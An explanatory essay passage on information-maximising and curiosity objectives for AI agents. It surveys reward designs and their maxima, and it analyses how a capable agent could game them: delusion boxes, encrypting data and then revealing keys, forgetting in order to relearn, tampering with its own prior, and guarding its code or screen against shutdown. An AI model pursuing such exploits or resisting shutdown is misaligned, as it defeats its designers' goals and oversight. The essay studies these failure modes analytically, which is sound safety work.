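Every method explored less with noise. LPM's exploration fell the least, but without noise it explored less than disagreement. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is small compared with the variation between runs, which was 14.6 points for LPM. The results are stronger in a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit, where LPM reached about 1,430 with a wall of random pixels and 1,340 when the agent could trigger random images itself.

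### Infomax

In 1988, Ralph Linsker proposed the infomax principle as an account of how a layer of a neural network might organise itself, rather than as a goal for an AI. Under this principle, the layer's output should carry as much information as possible about its input (that is, maximise the mutual information between the two), within limits such as the number of connections.

Suppose a camera shows one of four equally likely pictures and a layer can output only 0 or 1. If the layer outputs 1 for the first picture and 0 for the other three, this carries 0.81 bits about the picture. If it outputs 1 for two pictures and 0 for the other two, this carries 1 bit, so the second code scores higher under infomax.

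The principle describes how to encode what the camera sees, not where to point the camera, so it is no precedent for giving an agent the goal of maximising information. If the network could also choose its pictures, maximising the same formula would again be a form of entropy-seeking, because varied and unpredictable pictures would score higher, up to the limit of what the network's output could carry.

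The name has since acquired other uses. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026) uses an "InfoMax reward" to train a set of prompts for a language model so that each leads to a distinct line of reasoning. The reward favours variety in the model's output, not the amount of information the model takes in.

### Information rewards for language-model agents

Researchers also use information rewards to train language models that search, read documents or question people over several turns. A reward for the final answer alone does not show which turns helped, so IGPO, a 2025 method described in *A²TGPO* (2026), rewards each turn by how much it raises the probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

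*CIGPO* (2026) uses the logarithm of this probability. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1, which rises to 0.4 after one document, stays there after a second and reaches 0.8 after a third. In base-2 logarithms, the rewards for the three documents are 2 bits, 0 bits and 1 bit. Before any rescaling by the training algorithm, these rewards add up to the total change in the logarithm, so an agent cannot increase its total reward by reading something misleading and then correcting the mistake.

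This is information gain about a single question whose answer the trainer already knows. A document that taught the model a great deal about another subject would receive no reward, and neither would a page of random characters, unless it happened to change the model's answer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of such methods, says IGPO's main limitation is that it needs a reliable estimate of the probability of success. *CIGPO* calculates its probabilities with a frozen copy of the model, so that the reward for a document does not drift as training changes the model.

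Other designs measure information more crudely. For short answers, *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks whether the correct answer appears anywhere in the text the agent retrieves. A year, for example, could easily appear in an irrelevant passage. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), on models that ask users clarifying questions, counts the pieces of information each question brings out. It caps the reward so that one very productive question cannot dominate training, and penalises questions that make no progress.

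*InfoPO* (2026) calculates its information reward without needing a correct answer. It compares the probability of the agent's next action with and without the latest feedback, and gives a high reward when the difference is large. In principle, this could recreate the television problem, because an agent that copied a random number from a reply into its next action would appear to have gained a lot of information. *InfoPO* reports that high information rewards occur mainly on turns relevant to the task, and it combines this reward with one for the outcome.

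A language model that reasons without consulting anything receives no new percepts, so curiosity rewards concern its own output. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for responses to which it gave a low probability, and for responses whose value differs across several internal estimates. The first reward resembles surprisal, and the second resembles disagreement. Random text would also have a low probability, so the method depends on a separate reward for correct answers. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds a policy-entropy term with an upper limit. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) rewards differences between whole lines of reasoning instead of randomness in individual words.

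| Reward | Quantity it approximates | Response to pure noise |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Entropy of the next percept, plus what the agent has yet to learn | Stays high |
| Prediction error in ICM features | The same, for things related to the agent's actions | Low for noise outside the agent's control, high for noise it can trigger |
| Prediction error minus expected noise | What the agent has yet to learn | Falls once the noise estimate is accurate |
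| Random network distillation | Unfamiliarity of the percept | Falls if percepts repeat, stays high if new ones keep coming |
| Disagreement | Uncertainty about which model is right | Falls as the models converge |
| VIME | Information gain about the network's weights | Falls as the weights settle |
| Visit counts and pseudo-counts | Rarity of the state | Falls if states repeat or the model treats them as alike |
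| Entropy of visited states | Variety of states | High if the noise counts as part of the state |
| Policy entropy | Randomness of the agent's actions | No direct effect |
| Learning progress | Recent improvement in prediction | Averages zero once the model stops improving |
| Rise in the probability of the correct answer | Information about one question | Near zero unless the noise changes the answer |

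## Does the objective have a maximum?

"As much information as possible" is a definite goal only if some policy gets the most. There may be no such policy, because there is always a better one. Or several policies may have infinite expected scores, in which case the goal gives no way to rank them.

### Surprisal

Surprisal has no upper limit, but an entropy-seeker does not necessarily pursue ever rarer percepts, because it expects to see them less often. A percept with probability p adds p log₂(1/p) bits to the expected score, which is about 0.00002 bits for a one-in-a-million percept and at most 0.531 bits for any percept. With N possible percepts, the expected surprisal of the next one is at most log₂ N bits.

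There is no maximum if the agent can keep increasing N. Suppose it can order a screen with any number of random black or white pixels. A screen with n pixels supplies n bits per frame, so one with n + 1 pixels is always better and no screen is best. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, excludes such cases by assuming that the agent has finitely many actions and percepts. Leike also notes that a physical system of finite volume and energy can contain only a finite amount of information. But an agent that could acquire more volume or energy could raise that limit.

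The surprisal of a single percept may have no limit even when the expected surprisal does, so Aslanides and colleagues had to choose an arbitrary cap for Shannon-KSA. Their planner rates each action by its estimated value plus a bonus for actions it has simulated less often. To make the two comparable, it divides the value by the product of the number of steps and the range of possible utilities. This range is known for the other two agents. It is −1 to 0 for Square-KSA, and 0 to the starting entropy for an information-seeker with equal initial credences.

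The cap affects what the agent does. Suppose one of five actions offers 1 bit per step more than the others. With a cap of 10 bits, 600 simulations and a bonus of the usual size, the planner would simulate the better action about twice as often as each of the others. With a cap of 1,000 bits, it would give that action less than one extra simulation. A designer who knew that no percept had a probability below 1/1,024 could set the cap at 10 bits without guessing, but few environments come with such a guarantee.

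### Information gain

An information-seeker with a finite number N of hypotheses cannot expect to gain more information than its initial uncertainty, which is at most log₂ N bits. In the narrow version of the maze experiment, the agent had to find a dispenser that could be on any of 100 tiles. The total information it could gain over its lifetime was therefore log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. With a million equally likely positions, the total would have been only 19.9 bits.

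The agent gains most of this information in a single step. If it visits 50 tiles once each without receiving a reward, its uncertainty falls by only 0.28 bits, because the other 50 tiles are still unchecked. The first reward then reveals the dispenser's position and supplies the remaining 6.37 bits. After that, every policy is optimal. The agent in the experiment wandered at random, but any other way of breaking ties, harmless or not, would have satisfied the objective equally well.

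### Infinitely many hypotheses

An agent with infinitely many hypotheses can still have only a finite amount of information to gain. If the first hypothesis has a credence of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, the total uncertainty is exactly 2 bits. The total is infinite if credence falls slowly enough over the later hypotheses.

*Differential Shannon and Rényi entropies revisited* (2025) gives a standard example, in which the nth hypothesis has a weight proportional to 1/(n log² n), starting from n = 2. We can take logarithms to base 2 and group the hypotheses into blocks (n = 2 to 3, 4 to 7, 8 to 15 and so on). The kth block contains 2ᵏ hypotheses, each with a weight of at most 1/(2ᵏk²), so the block's total weight is at most 1/k². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite (about 1.645), so the weights can be rescaled to add up to 1.

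The entropy, however, also multiplies each weight by its surprisal, which is at least k bits in the kth block. Each block has a total weight of at least 1/(2(k + 1)²), so it adds at least k/(2(k + 1)²) bits, or roughly 1/(2k) for large k. The sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6 + … eventually passes any limit, and so does the entropy, but it grows so slowly that squaring the number of hypotheses adds only about half a bit.

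Baccetti and Visser (2012) show in *Infinite Shannon entropy* that weights proportional to 1/(n(log n)ᵃ) have a finite sum whenever a is greater than 1, but a finite entropy only when a is greater than 2. Raising the exponent in this example from 2 to 2.01 would therefore change the available information from infinite to finite, though the two priors would look almost identical over any short list of hypotheses.

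The universal prior, which gives an object a weight of 2 to the power −K if its shortest program has K bits, also has infinite entropy. *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability* (Tadaki, 2008) proves this by contradiction. If the entropy were finite, one could multiply each weight by K and still have a finite total. After rescaling, a program could approximate these new weights from below. A universal prior has to match every such set of weights to within a constant factor, but the ratio of the new weights to the old is proportional to K, which has no upper limit, so the entropy cannot be finite. The proof is about bit strings, but it carries over to environments because one can build an environment that displays any given string.

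This affects the information-seeker of Orseau et al., who concentrate on a prior of this kind. The agent would only ever receive finite information, because if the true environment has a shortest program of K bits, becoming certain of it gives a Kullback–Leibler gain of K bits. But the average over all possible environments is infinite, and an agent that plans for an endless future uses that average to choose a policy. If one policy runs an experiment every day and another runs one every century, both may have infinite expected gain, and the agent has no reason to prefer the faster one. The entropy-drop formula fails even for a single step, because it subtracts one infinite entropy from another.

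Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, avoid the problem by making the weights proportional to 2 to the power −K(1 + ε), where ε is a small positive number. This reduces the weights of complex environments enough to make the entropy finite. With ε = 0.01, the weight of an environment with a 1,000-bit program falls by an extra factor of about 1,000 relative to that of a very simple one. However, the maximum amount of information then depends on the designer's choice of ε, and it grows without limit as ε approaches zero.

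### Unbounded utility in general

Information shares this problem with other utilities that have no upper limit. In the St Petersburg game, a casino tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and pays 2ⁿ if the first heads comes on the nth toss. The payoff doubles each time the probability halves, so each possible result adds 1 to the expected payoff, which is infinite. If the casino instead paid the surprisal of the result, which is n for heads on the nth toss, the expected payoff would be 2. Surprisal grows only with the logarithm of improbability, which is why it took such thinly spread weights to make the entropy infinite.

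Other measures of information have no such guarantee. Suppose that pressing a button returns a file of any finite length, and the agent scores a point for every bit in it. Peter de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) considers an agent that gives some credence to every computable rule for what the button returns, with a computable lower limit on each credence. It proves that a computable utility function then has a finite expected value if and only if the utility is bounded. Unbounded utilities fail because a very short program can produce an enormous file, and credences with a computable lower limit cannot shrink fast enough to compensate. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore each add at least 1 point to the expected score. Scoring the logarithm of the file's length or of its ordering count doesn't help, because both logarithms are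 still unbounded.

De Blanc later extended the result to agents that act repeatedly, in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009). If their utility is a computable function of their percepts and has no upper limit, every policy has an infinite or undefined expected utility. The simplest remedy he suggests is to bound the utility function. Another is to use a smaller set of hypotheses, which is why the information-seeker in the maze had a finite supply of information.

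He also remarks that a utility equal to the Kolmogorov complexity of the percepts, which is not computable, would have a finite expected value even though it is unbounded. This holds for the example prior in his paper, which weights the ith program in proportion to 2^−i, but not for the universal prior, because the expected complexity is then essentially the divergent sum in Tadaki's proof.

*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) instead uses a number system that contains infinite numbers of different sizes. The St Petersburg game has an expected value of log₂ ω, where ω is one of these infinite numbers, and a probability p of playing it is worth p log₂ ω. This could let an agent rank some policies with infinite expected scores. But the approach violates the continuity axiom, because any positive real probability of receiving ω is worth more than the game. And if every policy has a better one,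 there would still be no best policy.

An unbounded utility function can make extreme gambles optimal even when every expected value is finite. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises an argument by the economist Robert Aumann that, if utilities are unbounded, then for any probability, however small, some prize is so good that a person would give up a long and happy life for that chance of winning it, even if losing meant death. An agent that maximised the expected number of bits it received would likewise give up a guaranteed 20 bits for a one-in-a-million chance of 21 million bits, even if losing meant its destruction.

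### Horizons and discounts

A fixed lifetime guarantees a best policy if the agent has finitely many actions and percepts. An agent with two actions, two percepts and three steps has only 128 deterministic policies, so at least one must score highest. Discounting also guarantees a best policy in an endless future, provided the information available at each step does not grow too fast. If each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, the total is finite when the available information grows by 10% per step, but not when it grows by 12%.

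Both remedies require an arbitrary choice of timescale. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calls the choice of horizon the only significant arbitrariness in the AIXI model. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* argues that discounting only appears to avoid choosing a lifetime, because the discount determines how far ahead the agent effectively looks. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) notes that for any fixed horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. Looking five steps ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

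How steeply an information-seeker discounts the future can determine whether it does any serious science. Suppose it can either learn 1 bit per step forever by collecting minor facts, or spend 100 steps building a telescope that then provides 1,000 bits at once. With a discount of 1% per step, the facts are worth 100 bits and the telescope 366, so it builds the telescope. With a discount of 10%, the facts are worth 10 bits and the telescope 0.027, so it collects the facts.

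A discount that falls more slowly can avoid a fixed horizon. If step k has a weight of 1/k², about half the weight remaining at step k lies within the next k steps, so the agent looks ahead roughly as many steps as it has already taken. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* compares this to people, who at age k seldom plan more than k years ahead. But Leike and Hutter report that under such a discount no policy for collecting rewards can approach the best possible value in every computable environment, even on average over time. For a policy to do so, the horizon must grow more slowly than the agent's age.

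Without a discount, an agent with an endless future can put off gathering information forever. If a sealed box contains 1 bit of information, opening it tomorrow is as good as opening it today, and the same is true every day. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* puts this as "Immortal agents are lazy". Maximising the average gain per step would make this worse, because a finite supply of information spread over an endless future averages zero under every policy.

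Postponement can remove the maximum even when the score is bounded. Suppose an agent may use a telescope only once, and the telescope improves while the agent waits, so that looking on day n provides 1 − 1/n bits. Each day is better than the one before, so there is no best day to look, and an agent that waits forever learns nothing. Wyeth and Hutter's theorem guaranteeing an optimal policy does not apply because it requires a continuous utility function, and here the score approaches 1 bit as the wait gets longer but is 0 if the agent waits forever. A discount of 10% per day restores a maximum, and the agent looks on day 4.

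### Does a limit moderate the agent?

Capping the score limits some of what the agent does to increase it, but not all. If no percept can score more than 10 bits, ten random pixels are enough for the maximum, and an entropy-seeker gains nothing from a larger screen. If the lifetime total cannot exceed 1,000 bits, the gamble on 21 million bits has an expected score of only 0.001 bits, so the agent keeps its certain 20. But an agent with a cap on each percept still scores highest by reaching the cap at every step. If there is a small chance that someone will switch off its screen, it can raise its expected score by preventing that. Discounting does not restrain the agent either, because it gives the agent a reason to raise its score sooner.

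Information gain has its own maximum, but noisy evidence may never quite reach it. Suppose a machine initially thinks a pump is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and it has a test that is right nine times in ten. The table shows what happens if every test reports that the pump is sound.

| Tests so far | Credence that the pump is sound | Uncertainty left (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
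| 1 | 0.9 | 0.469 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.095 |
| 3 | 0.9986 | 0.015 |
| 6 | 0.999998 | 0.00004 |

After the sixth test, the machine can expect to gain at most 0.00004 bits from further tests. But if it has nothing else to learn and its utility function ignores costs, it will run a seventh test even if this uses up the factory's entire budget. The small size of the gain affects the machine's choice only when it has something to compare the gain with.

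A fixed target can lead to similar behaviour. If an agent gets a utility of 1 once it has gained 6 bits, and 0 otherwise, it maximises its chance of reaching 6 bits. It will do whatever it takes to raise this chance, even from 99.9% to 99.99%. Once it is certain that it has reached the target, it has no reason to do more. But a real machine might assign some probability to an error in its memory or sensors, and so keep checking.

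The designer could instead let the agent accept any policy whose expected score reaches a target, an approach known as satisficing. This does not require a maximum. With a target of 10 bits per frame, any screen with at least ten random pixels will do. But a target of 10 bits of information gain would rule out every policy in the 100-tile maze, and if every policy had an infinite expected score, any target would allow them all. Satisficing also permits moderation without requiring it. The agent could get 10 bits by reading a book or by building a thousand telescopes, and which policy it adopts depends on how it searches for them.

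A resource budget, such as a fixed number of steps or a fixed amount of energy, can restore a maximum by leaving the agent with finitely many options. But it moderates the agent's behaviour only to the extent that it covers everything the agent might use. An agent limited to one kilowatt-hour could use it to persuade people to run experiments with their own electricity.

Subtracting a penalty for resource use gives the agent a reason to stop before the budget runs out. If each test of the pump carries a penalty of 0.01 bits, the machine will stop after three agreeing results, because a fourth test has an expected gain of only 0.0035 bits. But the designer then has to set a penalty in bits for everything the agent could use up or damage, and the agent will not count the loss of anything left off the list. Information maximisation was appealing partly because it seemed to spare the designer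 from making such a list.

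## Can the agent score well on data it has arranged for itself?

Caps and penalties can limit how much an agent does to raise its score, but they do not ensure that it earns the score by studying the world. An agent that controls its surroundings can control what reaches its sensors. Whether it can score well on data it has arranged for itself depends on the formula and on the agent's computing power.

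### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau model this problem with a delusion box, any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its own percepts. The box sits between the agent and the rest of the world, which they call the inner environment. At each step, the agent acts on the inner environment and gives the box a program. The box runs this program on whatever the inner environment sends and passes the result to the agent. A robot that could hold a photograph in front of its own camera would have a crude delusion box.

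Three of the four agents would use the box. The reinforcement learner programs it to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step, even if the agent is not certain that the box exists. If the agent expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it will start using the box by the time it is more than two-thirds confident that the box exists.

The goal-seeking agent's goal is defined by what it observes, and each step of delay halves the value of reaching it. Suppose the agent needs ten steps to reach its goal in the inner environment, but the box could display the observations that count as success after only three. The agent then does better with the box if it assigns a probability above 1 in 128 to the box working.

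The prediction-seeking agent makes the box show a simple pattern, because it would make mistakes predicting the real world. Both this agent and the goal-seeker have to stop seeing the inner environment, since they replace the observations it sends, whereas the reinforcement learner can falsify its reward and still see everything else.

The knowledge-seeking agent, whose utility is minus the prior weight of the hypotheses consistent with its history, has no such use for the box. Suppose it has 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses that all include a box but differ about the inner environment. If it makes the box show a pattern of its own, every hypothesis predicts that pattern, so none is ruled out and its utility stays at −1. If it instead makes ten observations of the inner environment, each of which rules out half the remaining hypotheses, its utility rises to −1/1,024. More generally, a program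 that the agent wrote itself can at best confirm that the box exists, but cannot distinguish between the many possible worlds that contain one.

Ring and Orseau call their claims "statements" supported by "arguments", not theorems. Their statement about the knowledge-seeker covers only the informed version, which knows the true probabilities. They claim that this agent will not use the box "consistently", and they expect an agent that still has to learn about its environment to behave similarly.

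Ring and Orseau also consider what happens if the environment can rewrite the agent's code. A reinforcement learner with a delusion box can always give itself maximum reward, so the only remaining threat is a change to its code. In a simplified case, they argue that its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive. A knowledge-seeker also has to protect its code, because a damaged agent would choose its actions badly, but surviving alone does not give it a high score. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI. They base this on its resistance to deceiving itself, not on an analysis of what else it would do.

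### Randomness and limited computation

Every environment in this model is a deterministic program, so a series of coin flips can appear only as a program with all the results written into it. Observing ten flips therefore rules out as many hypotheses as making ten yes-or-no observations about rocks or stars, and the agent values them equally. If the agent can reach a source of randomness, it doesn't need the box, because it can point its camera at static, as the entropy-seekers in the maze in effect did.

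An information-seeker avoids this only if its hypotheses include one in which the source is random. If all of them are deterministic, it will also treat each flip as a fact worth learning.

Agents in the model also have unlimited computing power, so they can work out what any program will display before they run it. Suppose a real machine programs its delusion box to show the digits of π, starting with the trillionth. An ideal agent could predict every digit. A machine that had not done the calculation could do no better than give each possible digit a probability of one tenth, so each digit it saw would have a surprisal of 3.32 bits. Orseau's argument that an agent already knows whatever it would show itself fails here, because the machine knows the program but not its output.

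### Compression progress

Compression progress, as Schmidhuber set it out in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), is a reward for agents with limited computing power. The agent stores its whole history and keeps looking for shorter descriptions of it. When its compressor improves, it receives

reward = C(old compressor, history) − C(new compressor, history),

where C is the length of the description in bits. Both compressors have to describe the same history, up to and including the latest percept. Otherwise, newly arrived data would lengthen the description and could hide the improvement.

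Suppose an agent has 50,000 records of falling apples, each 20 bits long, for a total of a million bits. It then discovers a law of motion that takes 500 bits to state and leaves 5 bits of error to store for each record. The new description takes 250,500 bits, so the agent receives a reward of 749,500 bits.

Schmidhuber uses this idea to explain much of human taste. He equates beauty, for a given observer, with having a short description, and interestingness with how quickly that description is getting shorter. A dark room is boring because there is nothing left to compress, and static is boring because the observer will never be able to compress it. A new song is interesting if the listener can find unfamiliar patterns in it, but it stops being interesting after ten plays in a row. He applies the same account to science, paintings and jokes, and to the way he grinned whenever he made progress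 at juggling.

In his Singularity Summit talk, Schmidhuber gave the example of an artist who could supposedly draw Barack Obama's face in five lines. A writer covering the talk live for The New Atlantis (2009) objected that people enjoy a Jackson Pollock painting in its full, uncompressed form, not the simple equations that might lie behind it. Even if Schmidhuber is right about why people enjoy art and science, an AI might have easier ways to make compression progress.

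### The encryption counterexample

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested how an agent could score well on data it had arranged for itself in the question session after the talk. According to *Unforeseen maximum*, he said that the goal would motivate an AI to build devices that generate random keys, use them to encrypt very regular streams of 1s and 0s, and reveal the keys.

Suppose a device encrypts a million zeros with a random 256-bit key. If the cipher is secure, the AI cannot tell the result from a million coin flips, so it has to store every bit. Once the device reveals the key, the AI can replace the stream with an instruction to encrypt a million zeros using that key. The key is part of its history, so it has to store those 256 bits in any case. The description shrinks from 1,000,256 bits to perhaps 300, and the AI scores almost a million bits. The program for the cipher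 might take several thousand more bits, but the AI can reuse it for every later device.

We can see why this works so well by adding up the rewards over a lifetime. New data lengthen the description when they arrive, and improvements to the compressor shorten it. An agent that starts with an empty history therefore earns a total of

(bits added by data on arrival) − (bits in the final description).

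The best data for this agent are hard to compress when they arrive and easy to compress later.

| Data received | Bits added on arrival | Bits in the final description | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million bits from a dark room | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |
| A million bits of static | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 50,000 apple records, before the agent discovers the law | 1,000,000 | 250,500 | 749,500 |
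| Another 50,000 apple records, after it discovers the law | 250,000 | 250,000 | 0 |
| A million encrypted zeros, then the key | 1,000,256 | About 300 | Almost 1,000,000 |

No other data could earn the agent much more reward than the encrypted zeros. A sensible compressor never uses many more bits than the raw data contains, so the total reward cannot much exceed the number of bits received. The device gives the agent over 99.9% of this limit. The agent can also earn almost a million bits from every new device, whereas it can earn the reward for discovering the law of motion only once.

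*Taking the AI's Perspective*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives a later version in which the devices generate complicated data from a simple seed and then reveal the seed. It suggests that this could satisfy the AI's goal thousands or millions of times more per second than talking to people would.

### Why the exploit needs limited computation

A reasoner with unlimited computing power would not need to wait for the key. It could try all 2²⁵⁶ keys (about 10⁷⁷), find the right one after seeing a few hundred bits of the stream, and then predict the rest. If it already had the program for the cipher, it would need about 256 bits to describe the stream both on arrival and at the end, so its compression progress would be close to zero. An ideal agent that sought information gain, and counted the key as something to learn, would get at most 256 bits from each device.

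Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a secure generator stretches a random seed of k bits into a stream of n bits, the stream has only k bits of entropy for an ideal observer, but almost n bits for an observer that can run only efficient algorithms. They also prove that the stream has almost no epiplexity, their measure of learnable structure. A reward based on epiplexity would therefore give the agent little reason to build encryption devices. But they argue that simple rules, such as those of Conway's Game of Life, can generate structure that a limited observer has to learn, so an agent with this reward might run simulations instead.

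To use the trick, an AI must be able to decrypt a stream with the key but not without it. A simple neural network that predicts the next camera frame probably couldn't use a key, so experiments with such networks would not reveal the problem. An AI that can write and run code could decrypt the stream in moments with the key, but no computer could search through 2²⁵⁶ possible keys. The exploit is therefore most relevant to the capable AI for which Schmidhuber proposed the goal.

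Moshe Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, discusses a similar case, which he credits to Steve Rayhawk. An agent sees 2n bits from a pseudorandom generator and then gets the n-bit seed, which halves the length of its description of the sequence. Looks notes that the gain disappears if computing time is ignored, because the agent could store the beginning of the sequence and have a program search for the matching seed. But he adds that compression progress is meant for agents that don't have the computing time for such a search.

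Schmidhuber also offers a version of C that adds the logarithm of the program's running time to its length, so that halving the running time lowers C by one bit. In theory, this removes most of the reward for the encryption device. Without the key, the AI could describe the stream with a program that stores the first 300 bits of the stream and tries every key until one reproduces them. The search would add fewer than 300 bits to C, so revealing the key would save only a few hundred bits instead of a million. But the AI could never run this program to check that it produced the right stream, so it would still have to store the stream in full.

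### How Schmidhuber might reply

Schmidhuber does not seem to have published a reply to Yudkowsky, but his papers suggest some answers. One is that compression progress is supposed to serve other goals. In the 2008 paper, he says the real goal of many cognitive systems is to solve problems that come from outside, and that curiosity helps when rewards for solving them are rare. He explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity could do harm. An agent with a job to do might lose reward by watching encrypted zeros all day. This is a reasonable defence of compression progress as an aid to learning, but it doesn't help if compression progress is the AI's only goal.

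He could also say that the AI would get bored, but he would need a different formula for that to follow. In his informal account, data are interesting only if they contain a regularity that the observer did not already know. After the first device, the AI knows that every stream consists of encrypted zeros, and only the key is left to find. This seems right as a description of human boredom, but his formula counts saved bits, and finding the thousandth key saves as many as finding the second.

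*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) offers another possible answer. It defines interestingness as the compression progress an agent can expect from further effort. Under standard assumptions about what data are likely, Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that the chance of another breakthrough roughly halves with each additional bit of model complexity the agent has explored since the last breakthrough. They found a similar trend when they ran every program up to a certain length in three simple computing systems, including 2.3 billion programs in one of them. An agent that followed this rule would soon give up on an encrypted stream, because it would make no progress on it.

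However, the rule is for an agent whose only knowledge of the data is its own record of progress. Herrmann and Schmidhuber say that a more experienced agent can also use what it knows about the content. An AI that had seen ten devices reveal their keys would presumably expect the eleventh to do the same. The key to a stored stream also fits what Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe as the most interesting kind of object, one that combines with the agent's existing history to make a shorter description possible.

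Looks proposes weighting compression progress by the importance of the data. Pseudorandom sequences would get a weight of zero, while books and pictures of human faces would get higher weights. He calls this less elegant but perhaps more practical. The designer would have to decide which data matter, and the AI might still find a way around the weights. *Unforeseen maximum* warns that if a designer penalises one bad option, the next-best option is often similar. Here, a device could encrypt copies of books and portraits instead of zeros.

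### Forgetting in order to relearn

An agent might also earn the same reward repeatedly by forgetting what it has learned and learning it again. Schmidhuber's agents store all their observations, which *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) calls "holy", so they cannot delete data in order to rediscover them. But an agent that could damage its own compressor could keep the data and forget the patterns in them.

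Suppose the agent with the apple records deletes its law of motion. Its description grows from 250,500 bits to a million, so it loses 749,500 bits of reward. It then receives another 50,000 records, which add a million bits because it no longer knows the law. When it rediscovers the law, its description shrinks from 2,000,000 bits to 500,500, and it gains 1,499,500 bits of reward. Its net gain is 750,000 bits, whereas the new records would have brought it no reward if it had remembered the law. It could have gained the same extra reward by delaying the discovery of the law until all the records had arrived.

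If the formula rewarded improvements but did not subtract losses, the agent could score 749,500 bits each time it forgot and rediscovered the law, without any new records.

In Schmidhuber's design, a separate algorithm improves the compressor, so the part of the agent that chooses actions cannot damage it directly, though a machine that could alter its own hardware might still be able to. If the designer measured progress only on a fixed set of data that the agent could not see or change, the agent could not raise its score by forgetting or encryption. Gains and losses would add up to the total improvement from start to finish, however often the agent forgot things in between. But the designer would have to choose the data, and once the agent had compressed them as far as it could, it would have no reason to learn anything else.

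An agent can also inflate its information gain by forgetting, if its score is calculated from its current memory. Suppose a machine thinks its pump is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and has a test that is always right. It can run the test, erase the result and run it again. With the Kullback–Leibler formula, it gains 1 bit per test if the score ignores the erasure. With the entropy drop, it gains 1 bit from each test and loses 1 bit from each erasure, provided the score covers both steps. The ideal information-seeker cannot raise its score this way under either formula, because its score depends on its complete history, which already includes the first result.

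### Rewriting the prior

The machine could also change its beliefs so that ordinary events become informative. Suppose it is 90% sure that its pump is sound. The perfect test then has an expected gain of 0.469 bits. Before running the test, the machine lowers its credence in a sound pump to 0.1%. If the test then reports a sound pump, the Kullback–Leibler gain is log₂(1/0.001), or 9.97 bits. The machine gave this result a probability of 90% before tampering, so tampering raises its expected score to about 8.97 bits.

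The entropy drop is less vulnerable because the uncertainty between two hypotheses can never exceed 1 bit. But the machine could still raise its score from 0.469 bits to 1 by resetting its credence to 50%, unless the formula also subtracted the resulting rise in uncertainty.

An agent whose utility function specifies the original prior has no reason to do any of this. It would value the test at 0.469 bits however its stored beliefs changed, and false beliefs would only lead it to choose worse experiments later.

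The trick works on an agent that tries to increase whatever number its scoring mechanism outputs. A reinforcement learner treats its reward this way, so a designer who supplies information gain as an ordinary reward recreates the original delusion box problem. The agent could replace the reward with the highest possible number without observing or learning anything.

### Making new facts to learn

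An agent can use a random generator to score well on some versions of information gain, as well as on surprisal. Suppose a machine rolls a die under a cup and then looks at it. If its hypotheses are only about whether the die is fair, and it is already sure the die is fair, looking provides no information gain. But if its hypotheses also cover the current state of the world, including which face is up, looking resolves log₂ 6, or about 2.585, bits of uncertainty after each roll, and the machine can do this repeatedly.

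The designer could subtract the uncertainty each roll creates, which would cancel the gain from looking. But this would also penalise the machine for any other action with an uncertain result, such as mixing two chemicals to see what happens. Observing the result would at most restore what the machine had lost, so an experiment would be worthwhile only if it also revealed something the machine had not already known.

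## What would a capable information maximiser do to people and their surroundings?

Random generators and encryption devices could give many information maximisers high scores without any help from people. Yet the best-known argument for building one is that it would protect humanity, because people are so informative.

### People as data

*AI Needs Us?* sets out the argument at length, claiming that human lives may have no short description and also appealing to chaos. The first few collisions of a billiard ball are easy to predict, but the essay cites a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry that predicting the 56th would mean allowing for every particle in the universe. Small errors in a model of human society could grow in the same way, so the AI would have to watch real people to find out what they did next. People would also keep giving it new things to learn, such as languages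 and inventions.

The argument is stronger still because the AI could turn Earth into telescopes later, but it could not bring humanity back. It therefore has a reason to wait while it is unsure what people might still teach it. It might also give up little by waiting, because Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light.

The humans-as-data argument applies only to an AI that values learning. In a reply to a commenter, the essay's author says an AI has to value learning about increasingly complex things to become superintelligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this kind of reasoning in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, from *If Anyone Builds It*. They argue that a capable AI could estimate how useful a piece of information would be for its other goals, and seek it for that reason alone. They imagine an AI that wants tasty cheesecake and uses up a galaxy testing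 every plausible kind. It then turns the remaining galaxies into the tastiest kind and never experiments again. If they are right, the humans-as-data argument applies only to an AI whose designers made information a final goal.

### The xAI proposal

Elon Musk has made a version of this argument the basis of xAI's approach to safety. According to NBC San Diego, he said in July 2023 that he wanted an AI that was "maximally curious, maximally truth-seeking". He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, which would require deciding whose morality to use. Fortune quoted him as saying that humanity was probably more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system combined.

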